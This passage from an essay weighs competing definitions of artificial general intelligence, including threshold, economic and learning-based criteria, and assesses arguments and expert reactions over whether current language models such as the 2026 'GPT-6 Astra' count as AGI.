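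To measure each faculty, evaluators would give the system a variety of private tasks, and an independent organisation would audit the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system that falls below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark for AGI and would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

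The comparison group has also changed. The 2026 sample represents all adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have a particular skill. A model could draft contracts better than the median member of this group and still do worse than nearly every lawyer. A result at the 50th percentile can represent much less skill than it did in the 2023 grid, at least for specialised work. The difference should be smaller for faculties that everyone uses, such as attention and memory.

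Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, instead of isolating the model. This is because companies often don't disclose how their products work, the parts may be hard to separate, and a test of the model alone may not predict how the product will perform. They acknowledge that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software and tools around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. They recommend at least giving the human participants the same tools.

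The framework can't yet produce a complete profile because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Learning is the most important of these gaps for the single-model definition. Burnell and colleagues include learning through practice, watching others, and reward and punishment, and argue that robust AI systems should also retain new skills over time.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, uses a much higher threshold in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). To count as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. DeepMind's Expert level uses the same percentile but requires it only for most tasks. A system that outperforms 95% of lawyers, accountants and programmers but only 80% of secondary school teachers could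 qualify as Expert AGI, but its teaching alone would disqualify it under the institute's definition.

No person could meet the institute's definition either, because nobody is among the best in every profession. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* makes the same point about its own "full" AGI, which it compares to the combined abilities of a large group of top experts. Full AGI must also learn efficiently and transfer skills to new domains, so a definition can combine a high threshold with the learning condition.

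Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of threshold. The institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, while Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in 2028. Some of the gap may exist because different people made the forecasts. But the Metaculus question requires four specific achievements, while the institute's definition covers whole professions, so the same person could reasonably give very different dates for each.

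### Economic value

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by number of jobs, hours worked or wages earned. The plural "systems" also allows for a collection of separate models.

OpenAI's charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that physical work is excluded, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. METR avoids the question in its working definition, which requires AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last for months. Todd takes the charter to mean that a system qualifies if employers would prefer it to a person for almost any job.

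*AGI Defined* raises the best-known objection in a closing note. If someone had written the definition in the early 1900s, when agriculture made up 70% of work worldwide, it "would have described the internal combustion engine". The note is unsigned, but the blogger shy credits it to Ng in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* and dates it to January 2024.

Taken literally, the objection fails because an engine is not "highly autonomous". A farmer still has to drive the tractor and decide when to plough. But a similar problem arises with autonomous machines. Suppose that 70% of people work on farms, and someone invents machines that can do all farm work without supervision. The machines outperform people at 70% of work, so they meet the definition. A generation later, the former farmers are teachers, builders and clerks, and food is so cheap that farming makes up only 5% of the economy.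 The same machines now outperform people at only 5% of economically valuable work, although they are no less capable than before.

Fixing the list of jobs at a certain date would avoid this, but developers could then build a machine for each job, so the definition would have the same weakness as any other fixed list. It is better to require that AI still outperform people at most valuable work after the economy has adjusted. The farm machines would fail this test because they couldn't do the work of teachers or clerks. A system that passed would have to keep taking on new kinds of work as people moved into them, so either it would need to learn or its developers would have to keep retraining it.

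Comparing people and machines job by job may also be misleading. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing exactly what workers did. A bank machine, for example, dispenses cash without doing the rest of a bank clerk's job. A system could therefore change an industry even if no employer would use it to replace a particular worker.

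Morris and colleagues raise two further objections to the charter. Economic value may not capture everything people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding. And a system produces economic value only when people use it. If the law required a human doctor to make every diagnosis, a better AI diagnostician would earn nothing from diagnosis. The charter's word "outperform" could refer to ability, which would avoid the second problem, but other economic definitions depend entirely on results. METR mentions $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP as examples.

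Profit is a particularly poor sign of generality, because a company could earn a fortune from a system that does one valuable thing. The same problem affects the "Modern Turing Test" proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI system has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Building a business would take a wide range of skills, but a narrow trading program might also pass the test, perhaps by luck.

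### What thresholds reveal and what they miss

The main advantage of threshold definitions is that outsiders can check them. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone to confirm that a model was trained jointly or to calculate how efficiently it learned. But an evaluator can ask a system to write a legal brief and have a lawyer compare it with one written by a colleague. Checking a broad threshold takes a lot of work, however. Nobody has built the benchmark needed to apply the Levels of AGI, and a full test of the charter's threshold would have to cover most of the economy.

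Thresholds also correspond more closely to effects on the world. If a bundle of separate models did most paid work, people would lose their jobs just as they would if one model did it. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job losses to become a concern at the Expert level, and they think the most extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. Todd considers the human level important because AI with a narrower range than people's remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while AI that could do almost everything would be more like an addition to the labour force and might speed up economic growth dramatically.

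Performance alone is a poor guide to cost and speed. In 2025, Science News reported that o3 cost about $30 per ARC-AGI puzzle in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. Few employers would pay that much for a small task, however good the answer. The hiring version of the charter takes price into account, because an employer would, while DeepMind's 2023 grid leaves it out. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed across all ten faculties, since a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

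Most importantly, these definitions leave out how a system will cope with work that nobody has tested it on. If system X learned to sort parcels from 10 examples and system Y needed 10,000 to do it equally well, a threshold on existing skills would put them at the same level. But a company that introduced a new accounting method would find X far more useful.

Some of the definitions partly fill this gap by treating learning as another skill. Levels of AGI includes the ability to learn new skills, Marcus and Brundage include unfamiliar video games, and the Metaculus question limits how long a system can practise one game. Of the three, the Metaculus test is the easiest to prepare for, because its game is known in advance. None of these definitions requires joint training, so they allow a wider range of designs.

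### The five test cases

The table applies the single-model definition and one definition from each family to the five test cases. Suppose that the frozen model can see images and slightly outperforms the median professional at most mental work that fits into one conversation. Suppose also that its developers let it practise *Montezuma's Revenge* within the time limit before they froze its weights. Finally, suppose that the charter covers only non-physical work.

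| Test case | Single-model definition | Metaculus, weakly general AI | DeepMind, Competent AGI | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | No | No | No | No |
| Bundle | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Frozen model | Only if temporary learning is enough | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Equipped model | Only if learning outside the weights is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its notes work well |
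| Quick learner | Not at first | Not at first | Not at first | Not at first |

**The bundle** could meet only the charter's definition. It would do so if its thousand tasks covered most paid work and it could do them with little supervision, even though each specialist has separate weights. That would be hard because most jobs combine many tasks, and the bundle passes each request to only one specialist. It fails the Metaculus test because that test requires a "unified" system, which rules out an assembly of this kind. Under the DeepMind grid it remains narrow, however well it does its thousand tasks, because it cannot learn new ones. If its developers added a good coordinator and automated the training of new specialists, as Drexler proposed, it could become a Competent AGI on that grid, but the single-model definition would still exclude it.

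The frozen model meets the Metaculus criteria because the four tasks don't require it to remember earlier conversations. It can also count as a Competent AGI, since Morris and colleagues require it to learn new skills but don't specify how long it must keep them. A test that fits into one conversation would not reveal that the model forgets everything afterwards. DeepMind's 2026 framework would reveal this weakness because it treats memory as a separate faculty. The charter is harder to satisfy because most jobs require remembering earlier work. An accountant who forgot her clients every night would not outperform her colleagues, however well she worked for an hour at a time. Under the single-model definition, whether the frozen model qualifies depends on whether learning has to last.

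**The equipped model** has the same weights as the frozen model, but it can use notes to complete longer jobs. It meets the charter's definition if the notes let it outperform people at most work. The frozen model already meets the other two threshold definitions, so the notes make no difference to those. The single-model definition is stricter if it requires the model itself to retain what it learns. An employer probably wouldn't care where the information was stored unless the job required a skill that notes can't preserve.

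**The quick learner** fails every definition at first and would meet them at very different times. It could meet the Metaculus definition after learning only four tasks, while still unable to translate a sentence or cook a meal. To become a Competent AGI or meet the single-model definition, it would have to learn and retain a wide range of skills. It might satisfy Todd's version of the charter much sooner. If it could learn any job from a few examples, employers might prefer it to people for almost every vacancy before it had learned more than a handful of jobs.

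## Whether today's language models already qualify

The frozen model and the equipped model resemble products people use every day, so the dispute over how to classify them also applies to real systems. Some researchers think existing language models are already AGIs.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the language models of the time, such as ChatGPT and Claude, already qualified. They compared these models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but unlike its predecessors, it could be programmed for many kinds of calculation, and it is now known as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They expected people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way, even though those models invented court cases and made simple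 arithmetic mistakes.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a stronger claim in an invited comment for the journal Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Their fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics. Erika Johnson, who reported on the essay for the University of California San Diego, quotes Chen's summary of their conclusion: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are large language models.)

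### The argument in four premises

Neither text sets out its argument in steps, but this version covers most of both:

1. A system has general intelligence if it is competent across a wide range of fields, roughly as an ordinary person is. It doesn't have to be perfect.
2. The right evidence for this is what the system does.
3. Current language models show this range, even on tasks that nobody prepared them for.
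4. The learning they do is enough.

If all four are true, current language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues hold that general intelligence doesn't require perfection. It requires enough breadth, which they define as ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth, which they define as strong performance within each. They illustrate how much is enough with clear examples, such as people, who have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't. According to Erika Johnson, they also deny that a generally intelligent system must master every task, think as people do or outperform them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig prefer scoring systems on many dimensions to giving a single yes or no, and they don't use an ordinary person's ability as the threshold. They do, however, see a real break between narrow systems and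 general ones.

Both texts judge machines by their behaviour. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They want to treat machines the same way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject what they call prescriptive criticism, which requires an AGI to be built in a certain way as well as pass a test. They think passing a good test should be enough, and that people should improve a test that isn't good enough. The one-model condition is prescriptive in this sense, so they would presumably reject it, although the models they had in mind probably meet it.

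Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that language models can competently do almost any information task that people can do, as long as the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the result can be measured. This excludes catching a ball, as well as work that nobody knows how to score, such as comforting a friend. Within those limits, they stress that the models can do tasks their designers never imagined. They consider a system narrow if it can do only the tasks its engineers had in mind, even if there are many of them. By that standard Gato, with its 604 chosen tasks, would probably be narrow.

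Chen and colleagues arrange their evidence in three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle, expert tier includes gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers and don't need to reach the third to count as generally intelligent, because hardly any person reaches it.

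The texts differ most on learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat in-context learning as especially important, because it extends a model's range beyond its training data to anything a user can describe. Chen and colleagues mainly argue that slow learning doesn't count against a system's intelligence. The fourth premise therefore combines the claim that the models learn well with the claim that poor learning wouldn't matter much.

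### What an ordinary level of ability means

A generally intelligent system can clearly make mistakes, since people make them all the time, but it is hard to decide which failures are serious enough to disqualify a system.

Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues start from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics say that some of these tasks require a body, Chen and colleagues accuse them of bias towards humans and mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Story replies that an alien without a body might be intelligent and still fail their definition. He is right, but Chen and colleagues could fix this by excluding physical tasks from the definition, as many recent definitions do.

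Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that general intelligence may require forming and pursuing new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues concede that current models typically act only when a user gives them a task, but they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Conner finds this reply much too quick. The single-model definition doesn't require a system to have its own goals, and a consultant isn't less capable because they work only when a client calls. However, a good consultant also notices problems that the client hasn't mentioned. A model that can't do this lacks a skill that many jobs require, so it is less broadly capable.

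Todd objects to the choice of an ordinary person as the standard. In early 2026 he argued that language models were impressively general but still worse than almost all humans at some mental tasks. His examples included managing any project longer than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while someone tries to scam you. The models also could not finish the children's video game Pokémon.

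Chen and colleagues can reply that every person has gaps too, but most people's gaps are in specialised skills they never had a reason to learn. A lawyer who can't read an X-ray, for example, could probably have become a radiologist. The gaps on Todd's list are in skills that nearly everyone picks up without special training, so they seem more relevant to whether a system has the range of an ordinary person. His list predates GPT-6 Astra, and some of those gaps may have closed since.

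*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) casts doubt on the idea of a single human level, arguing that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others, and to make surprising errors even where it excels. If so, there may be no natural way to rank it above or below a person on one scale. This is a problem for Todd as well as for Chen and colleagues, because both must decide how much weight each gap deserves.

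Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to using an individual as the standard because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. They are right that a person working alone, without a language or tools that other people made, would achieve very little. But language models also learned from what other people wrote, so an individual raised in a culture is a reasonable comparison for a model trained on a culture's writing.

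### Whether behaviour is enough

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) says that the argument fails regardless of the evidence, because its definition of intelligence is flawed. He says that Chen and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks without explaining "cognitive". If a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence, the definition is circular. He also considers it too broad, because a definition based on performance can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't found pyrite.

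Feser holds that intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He argues that a computer can't do this because it responds only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, a distinction he takes from John Searle. The word "love" usually expresses the concept of love, so a program that tracks how people use the word can write as if it had the concept. He compares this to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however good the trick, because we know what kind of method the magician uses.

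The comparison assumes that we understand a language model as well as a magician understands a card trick. Researchers know how they trained the network, but they can't explain in detail how its abilities emerged, as Bergen acknowledges in Erika Johnson's report. The point about symbols also seems to count against human understanding, because neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals, not to meanings. Feser, who wrote a book on human nature called *Immortal Souls*, could reply that there is more to the human mind than neurons. The disagreement would then be about what minds are, which no test of a language model could settle.

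Feser's objection has little effect on the single-model definition, which requires broad capability and efficient learning but not understanding in his sense. A model that prepares a company's accounts correctly, learns a new tax rule from one example and explains its work to the auditors has the relevant abilities, even if Feser would call them simulated. He does show that "intelligence" can mean more than this, and that Chen and colleagues haven't ruled that meaning out.

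In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) makes the related argument that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding or intelligence. He would change his mind if that mechanism could not fully account for what a system does. But knowing that a network predicts tokens doesn't explain how it solves a particular geometry problem, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how a student solves it. Even a complete explanation of the mechanism wouldn't rule out intelligence, since a complete account of a person's neurons wouldn't show that she lacks it.

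Tim Maudlin's objection, in the comments on Daily Nous, is harder to answer. He imagines a huge look-up table, a list that pairs every possible typed message with a good reply. It could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. The usual response is that such a table could never exist. Even if messages were limited to 100 tokens, with 50,000 possible tokens in each position, it would need

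$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

entries, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because the table shows that good answers and intelligence are different things. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good answers can be much smaller than the universe. This last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

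His other argument, which doesn't rely on the table, is that it is reasonable to use everything we know about where an answer came from. When we judge that a person is intelligent, we also know that she is a human using an ordinary brain, without a phone hidden under the desk. He compares this to recognising fruit in a shop, where a quick look is normally enough, but not if you know that people have been making convincing fakes.

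Probability theory supports him. Let $G$ be the claim that a test-taker has the broad ability an exam is meant to reveal, and $B$ the fact that it passed. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid B)}{P(\text{not } G \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid G)}{P(B \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose that any person or model with the ability would pass the exam, and that each is as likely to have the ability as not before taking it. If only 1% of people without the ability would pass, a pass raises the odds that a person has it to 100 to 1. A model trained on thousands of similar questions might have a 50% chance of passing without the ability, so a pass raises its odds to only 2 to 1. These figures are invented, but they show why drawing different conclusions from the same behaviour isn't mere prejudice.

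By the same formula, behaviour can also be convincing. If the exam consists of problems unlike anything in the training data, the model's chance of passing without the ability might fall to 5%, and a pass would raise the odds to 20 to 1. So behaviour can be the right evidence, as Chen and colleagues claim, but its strength depends on how unfamiliar the tasks are. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is similarly cautious about whether language models have minds. It examines arguments that the models' humanlike behaviour breaks down in new situations and arguments that this behaviour has some other cause, and finds both powerful but neither decisive.

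### Whether the breadth goes beyond the training data

The best-known reply to Chen and colleagues, Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is a longer version of a response that he, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro published in Nature. They argue that AGI has historically meant flexible competence in new situations, and that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of this because developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or on artificial data that closely resembles them.

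Marcus and his co-authors give the example of experiments in the 1960s in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. The group also cites medical studies in which models answered correctly even when key information was missing, yet became unreliable after small changes to the questions. A correct answer without the necessary information suggests that the model recognised the question.

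In another study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently. This matters more than an ordinary mistake because it makes it harder to know which answers to check. A professor who is asked about a subject she barely knows can usually warn you. Chen and colleagues defend the models' false statements by pointing out that people have false memories too, but this doesn't address the difference in how well people and models can tell when they are likely to be wrong.

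Marcus and his co-authors also cite economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years and a 2025 report that only a minority of companies see meaningful returns from it. This evidence is weaker, because returns depend on prices, regulation and how quickly companies reorganise, as well as on what the models can do. Some of the cited studies also date from 2023 and describe much older models.

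Their historical claim is only partly right. Legg and Hutter did emphasise a wide range of environments in 2007, but Gubrud's 1997 definition already included replacing people in industry, so economic definitions of AGI are not a recent corruption of the term.

Goertzel, who helped to popularise the name AGI, has argued that the breadth of language models comes largely from the breadth of their training data, and that they don't generalise far beyond it. A model may be competent at law, cookery and chemistry because people have written a great deal about all three, and that competence may not help it with a subject its training data doesn't cover.

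Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge that developers may tune a model to the exact type of question on an exam, and they propose using new tasks instead. For example, they made up the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "hot" and "icy", and suggested asking a model to list some. The model could not have learned the task by name, so a good answer would require it to combine information about opposites and spelling. But a model trained since 2023 may well have had their article in its training data, so the example is no longer reliable.

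GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are the best available evidence against Goertzel's argument, since the breadth of the model's training data alone can't easily explain them. Practice on similar games may have helped, so the results show that a current model can generalise to new rules within a familiar kind of problem, but not that it can do so in a field where people have written very little.

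Good coverage could also let a model do most of an accountant's work, for example, without generalising far, because most of that work closely resembles what other accountants have done before. The model would then be broadly capable in the sense of handling known tasks. But it would fail when the tax system changed unless it could learn the new rules, which is why the remaining premise is so important.

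### Whether temporary learning is enough

Critics object that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, Chen and colleagues reply that slower learning doesn't necessarily mean less intelligence. A chess master who needed ten years to reach her level is just as good a player as one who reached it in one year.

How long a player took to learn doesn't affect how good they are at chess, but speed of learning does matter to general intelligence. Suppose one player took ten years to learn chess and another took one, and each needs the same time again for every new skill. After forty years, the slow learner has mastered four skills and the fast one forty. They are equally good at chess, but anyone who needed help with an unfamiliar problem would prefer the fast learner. The chess analogy supports definitions based only on existing skills,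 such as a threshold definition. It is incompatible with the single-model definition, which makes efficient learning a separate condition.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a better argument, because in-context learning can be fast even when the original training was slow. The main objection is that this learning doesn't last. Todd estimated that a model's input can hold about a week of experience, and he counts learning from experience over longer periods among the skills at which models are worse than almost everyone.

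The same objection came up in the discussion of *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post. The post argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reason about new problems, make plans, pursue goals and attempt most human tasks. One commenter replied that summarising old input and retrieving stored documents "only get you so far", and that continual learning would require a change of design rather than a larger model. Another thought that agents which update their own notes and work in groups already have a weak form of continual learning, and that this might be just enough. The commenters largely agreed about what the models could do but disagreed about whether taking notes counts as learning.

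OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks that writing things down can count as learning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that AGI might mean a language model that can learn continuously, and asked whether writing things down was only a step on the way. Brockman said that whether memory is in the weights or in a "scratchpad" is a detail, and that what matters is whether the system can learn from you and adapt to your needs. He added that two years earlier people in the field would have said that models needed very long inputs, but that a scratchpad and shorter inputs had gone "unreasonably far".

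Brockman's position is reasonable for someone who wants a useful system, and the experiments with stored notes support it for tasks that last about an hour. But he tests the whole system, not the model alone as the single-model definition requires. He also leaves open whether notes can preserve skills that develop over months. If they could, it would be hard to explain why it matters where the memory is stored, but until someone shows that they can, the location matters.

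### General but not human-level

Much of this disagreement disappears if generality and skill level are separate questions. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has proposed calling any AI an AGI if it can act or think across a very wide range of domains. He would reserve "human-level AGI" for systems about as competent as people across a similarly large and useful range. By these definitions, he considered OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 an AGI but far from a human-level one.

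Kokotajlo treats goal-directed behaviour as a third, independent property. He considered the Go program AlphaGo goal-directed but narrow, and GPT-3 general but not goal-directed. Some of DeepMind's game-playing agents had both properties, but their range was much smaller than a person's and they weren't very good within it. He expected such systems to become more competent and cover more tasks as developers made them larger and trained them on more varied data.

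His vocabulary has the clear advantage of letting people agree that GPT-3 differed in kind from a chess engine without implying that it could do an office job. It also fits the contrast with narrow AI that the term AGI was meant to draw. But most people who ask whether AGI has arrived want to know whether AI has reached human level, so answering "yes, in 2020" would mislead them. Todd similarly objects that applying the term to current models makes AGI sound less important than it is, because people will reasonably ask why so little has changed.

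*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature essay, argues that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. Kokotajlo's distinction helps explain why this matters. The modest claim that language models have a general kind of intelligence has been plausible for years. The claim that they match people in all areas needs much more evidence, and an argument for the first claim can easily sound like an argument for the second.

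### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman told journalists he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* adds that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In an interview with Stratechery before the announcement, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. His claim was therefore closer to a prediction about how people will look back on this period than to a finding about one model.

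OpenAI was more cautious than its president. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), the company's official launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't use the term. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term".

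Jensen Huang, whose company supplied the chips, wrote on X on 6 September, without qualification, that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations by Huang. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but his September post didn't mention this test. Gil Luria, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, said Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this was hypothetical until somebody saw it happen. TechSpot reports that on an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, Huang dismissed AGI as a goal and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. A system that excels only at certain tasks is narrow, so this remark comes close to reversing the term's meaning.

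The AGI Society compared Astra against many tests for AGI that researchers have proposed. It concluded that AGI has no generally accepted empirical test, and that Astra had not been directly evaluated on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

For the Turing test, the society lists only evidence from earlier GPT models, including a March 2025 experiment in San Diego in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. It also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace test, which a system passes by creating something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. That test may be too easy for a language model. Nobody can explain in detail how these networks produce most of their answers, so even an ordinary poem might qualify.

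The society's comparison includes several tests that language models rarely take, such as the coffee test, the robot college student test and driving a car. It also includes the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which generates new interactive environments and can adjust to systems of very different speeds and abilities. Such a test would suit the single-model definition better than another conversation with a judge, because it measures how well a system adapts.

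Most of the direct evidence consists of benchmark results that OpenAI reported:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Work by AI agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks done through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many fields | 57.2% |
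| AutomationBench | Automating work | 41.4% |

These percentages don't measure how far Astra is from the human level. Hardly anyone could answer 57% of specialist questions from dozens of fields, so that score is far above an ordinary person's. Its 72.6% for computer use may be above or below an office worker's score, depending on how hard the tasks are. The table shows that Astra can do several kinds of difficult work but often fails at some of them. To compare its breadth with a person's, testers would have to give people the same tasks.

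### How experts responded

According to The Next Web, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence to call Astra an AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to the model can test this prediction. If such failures turned out to be rare and unimportant, they would be only weak evidence that Astra isn't broadly capable.

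Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects for a different reason. She doesn't think the public evidence shows that Astra is an AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks smarter than which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools. These questions are fair, but they are equally a reason not to deny confidently that Astra is an AGI. Someone who adopts a particular definition can still look for evidence that a model meets it.

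Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop *A Definition of AGI* and then directed people to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. The accusation is partly fair, because Roytburg presents the ten tasks as things a well-educated adult can do, but one of them, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, is beyond almost every adult.

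The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", although he finds the models astounding. He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This illustrates how a model can complete a task without being able to do it unaided. It is poor evidence about Astra, however, because it was a single attempt with an earlier model.

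Halperin also suggests looking at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, which should rise by roughly one percentage point for every extra point of economic growth that investors expect from AI. These rates have climbed by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government debt have fallen on average around major model releases. This is evidence that investors don't expect an economic transformation soon. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model is general, because a broadly capable model could still be too expensive, unreliable or tightly regulated to transform the economy.

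### Applying the three conditions

Astra probably meets the one-model condition, although the public evidence is thin. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI isn't discussing the model's architecture. Axios reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, and that other models played a significant role in supervising it. That supervision doesn't make Astra several models, just as distillation wouldn't. If a product secretly sent some requests to a separately trained model, the product as a whole would fail the condition, though each model in it might still pass. OpenAI could settle whether Astra meets the condition by publishing how it works.

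Whether current models are broadly capable depends partly on what "broad" means. If it means able to attempt most kinds of mental work and competent at many of them, there is strong evidence that they are. A single model can now write software, operate ordinary programs, solve research-level mathematics problems and learn unfamiliar games. By Kokotajlo's looser standard, language models have been broad since 2020. If "broad" means matching a well-educated adult in every major domain, nobody has shown that a current model qualifies, and GPT-5 fell well short in 2025. Choosing between these meanings is a matter of definition, but testers could determine whether Astra meets the stricter one.

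Astra can learn the rules of a new game in about as few moves as a person, but what it learns this way lasts only as long as the harness preserves it. People agree on these main facts but disagree about whether such a model learns efficiently, mostly because some require the learning to last and others don't.

The table shows how the answers combine for a model like Astra, assuming that it is one jointly trained network.

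| Meaning of "broadly capable" | Temporary learning is enough | Learning must last, but notes count | The weights must retain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent at many kinds of mental work | Yes | Probably, for skills that notes can record | No |
| Equal to a well-educated adult in every domain | Not shown | Not shown | No |

The affirmative case is therefore sound under the more lenient meanings, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept. The last column fits the single-model definition better, because that definition is about the model and because much of what people learn takes years. On that reading, no current language model is known to qualify, and a higher score on a test that fits into one session would not change that. A better test would be to give the model a month of work in an unfamiliar trade, then take away its notes and check what it could still do.

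## Who uses which definition, and what depends on it

Few people who talk about AGI would want to run a month-long test like that, because they need the term for other purposes. Forecasters need a question they can settle on a particular day, so Metaculus asks about four specific achievements. Cognitive scientists want to know how abilities relate to each other, and they tend to produce profiles, such as Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten domains. Safety researchers mainly want to know when AI could cause great harm or transform the economy, so METR's definition covers the vast majority of cognitive tasks and doesn't specify how developers build the system. Lawmakers need a definition that a company can apply to its own product before releasing it.

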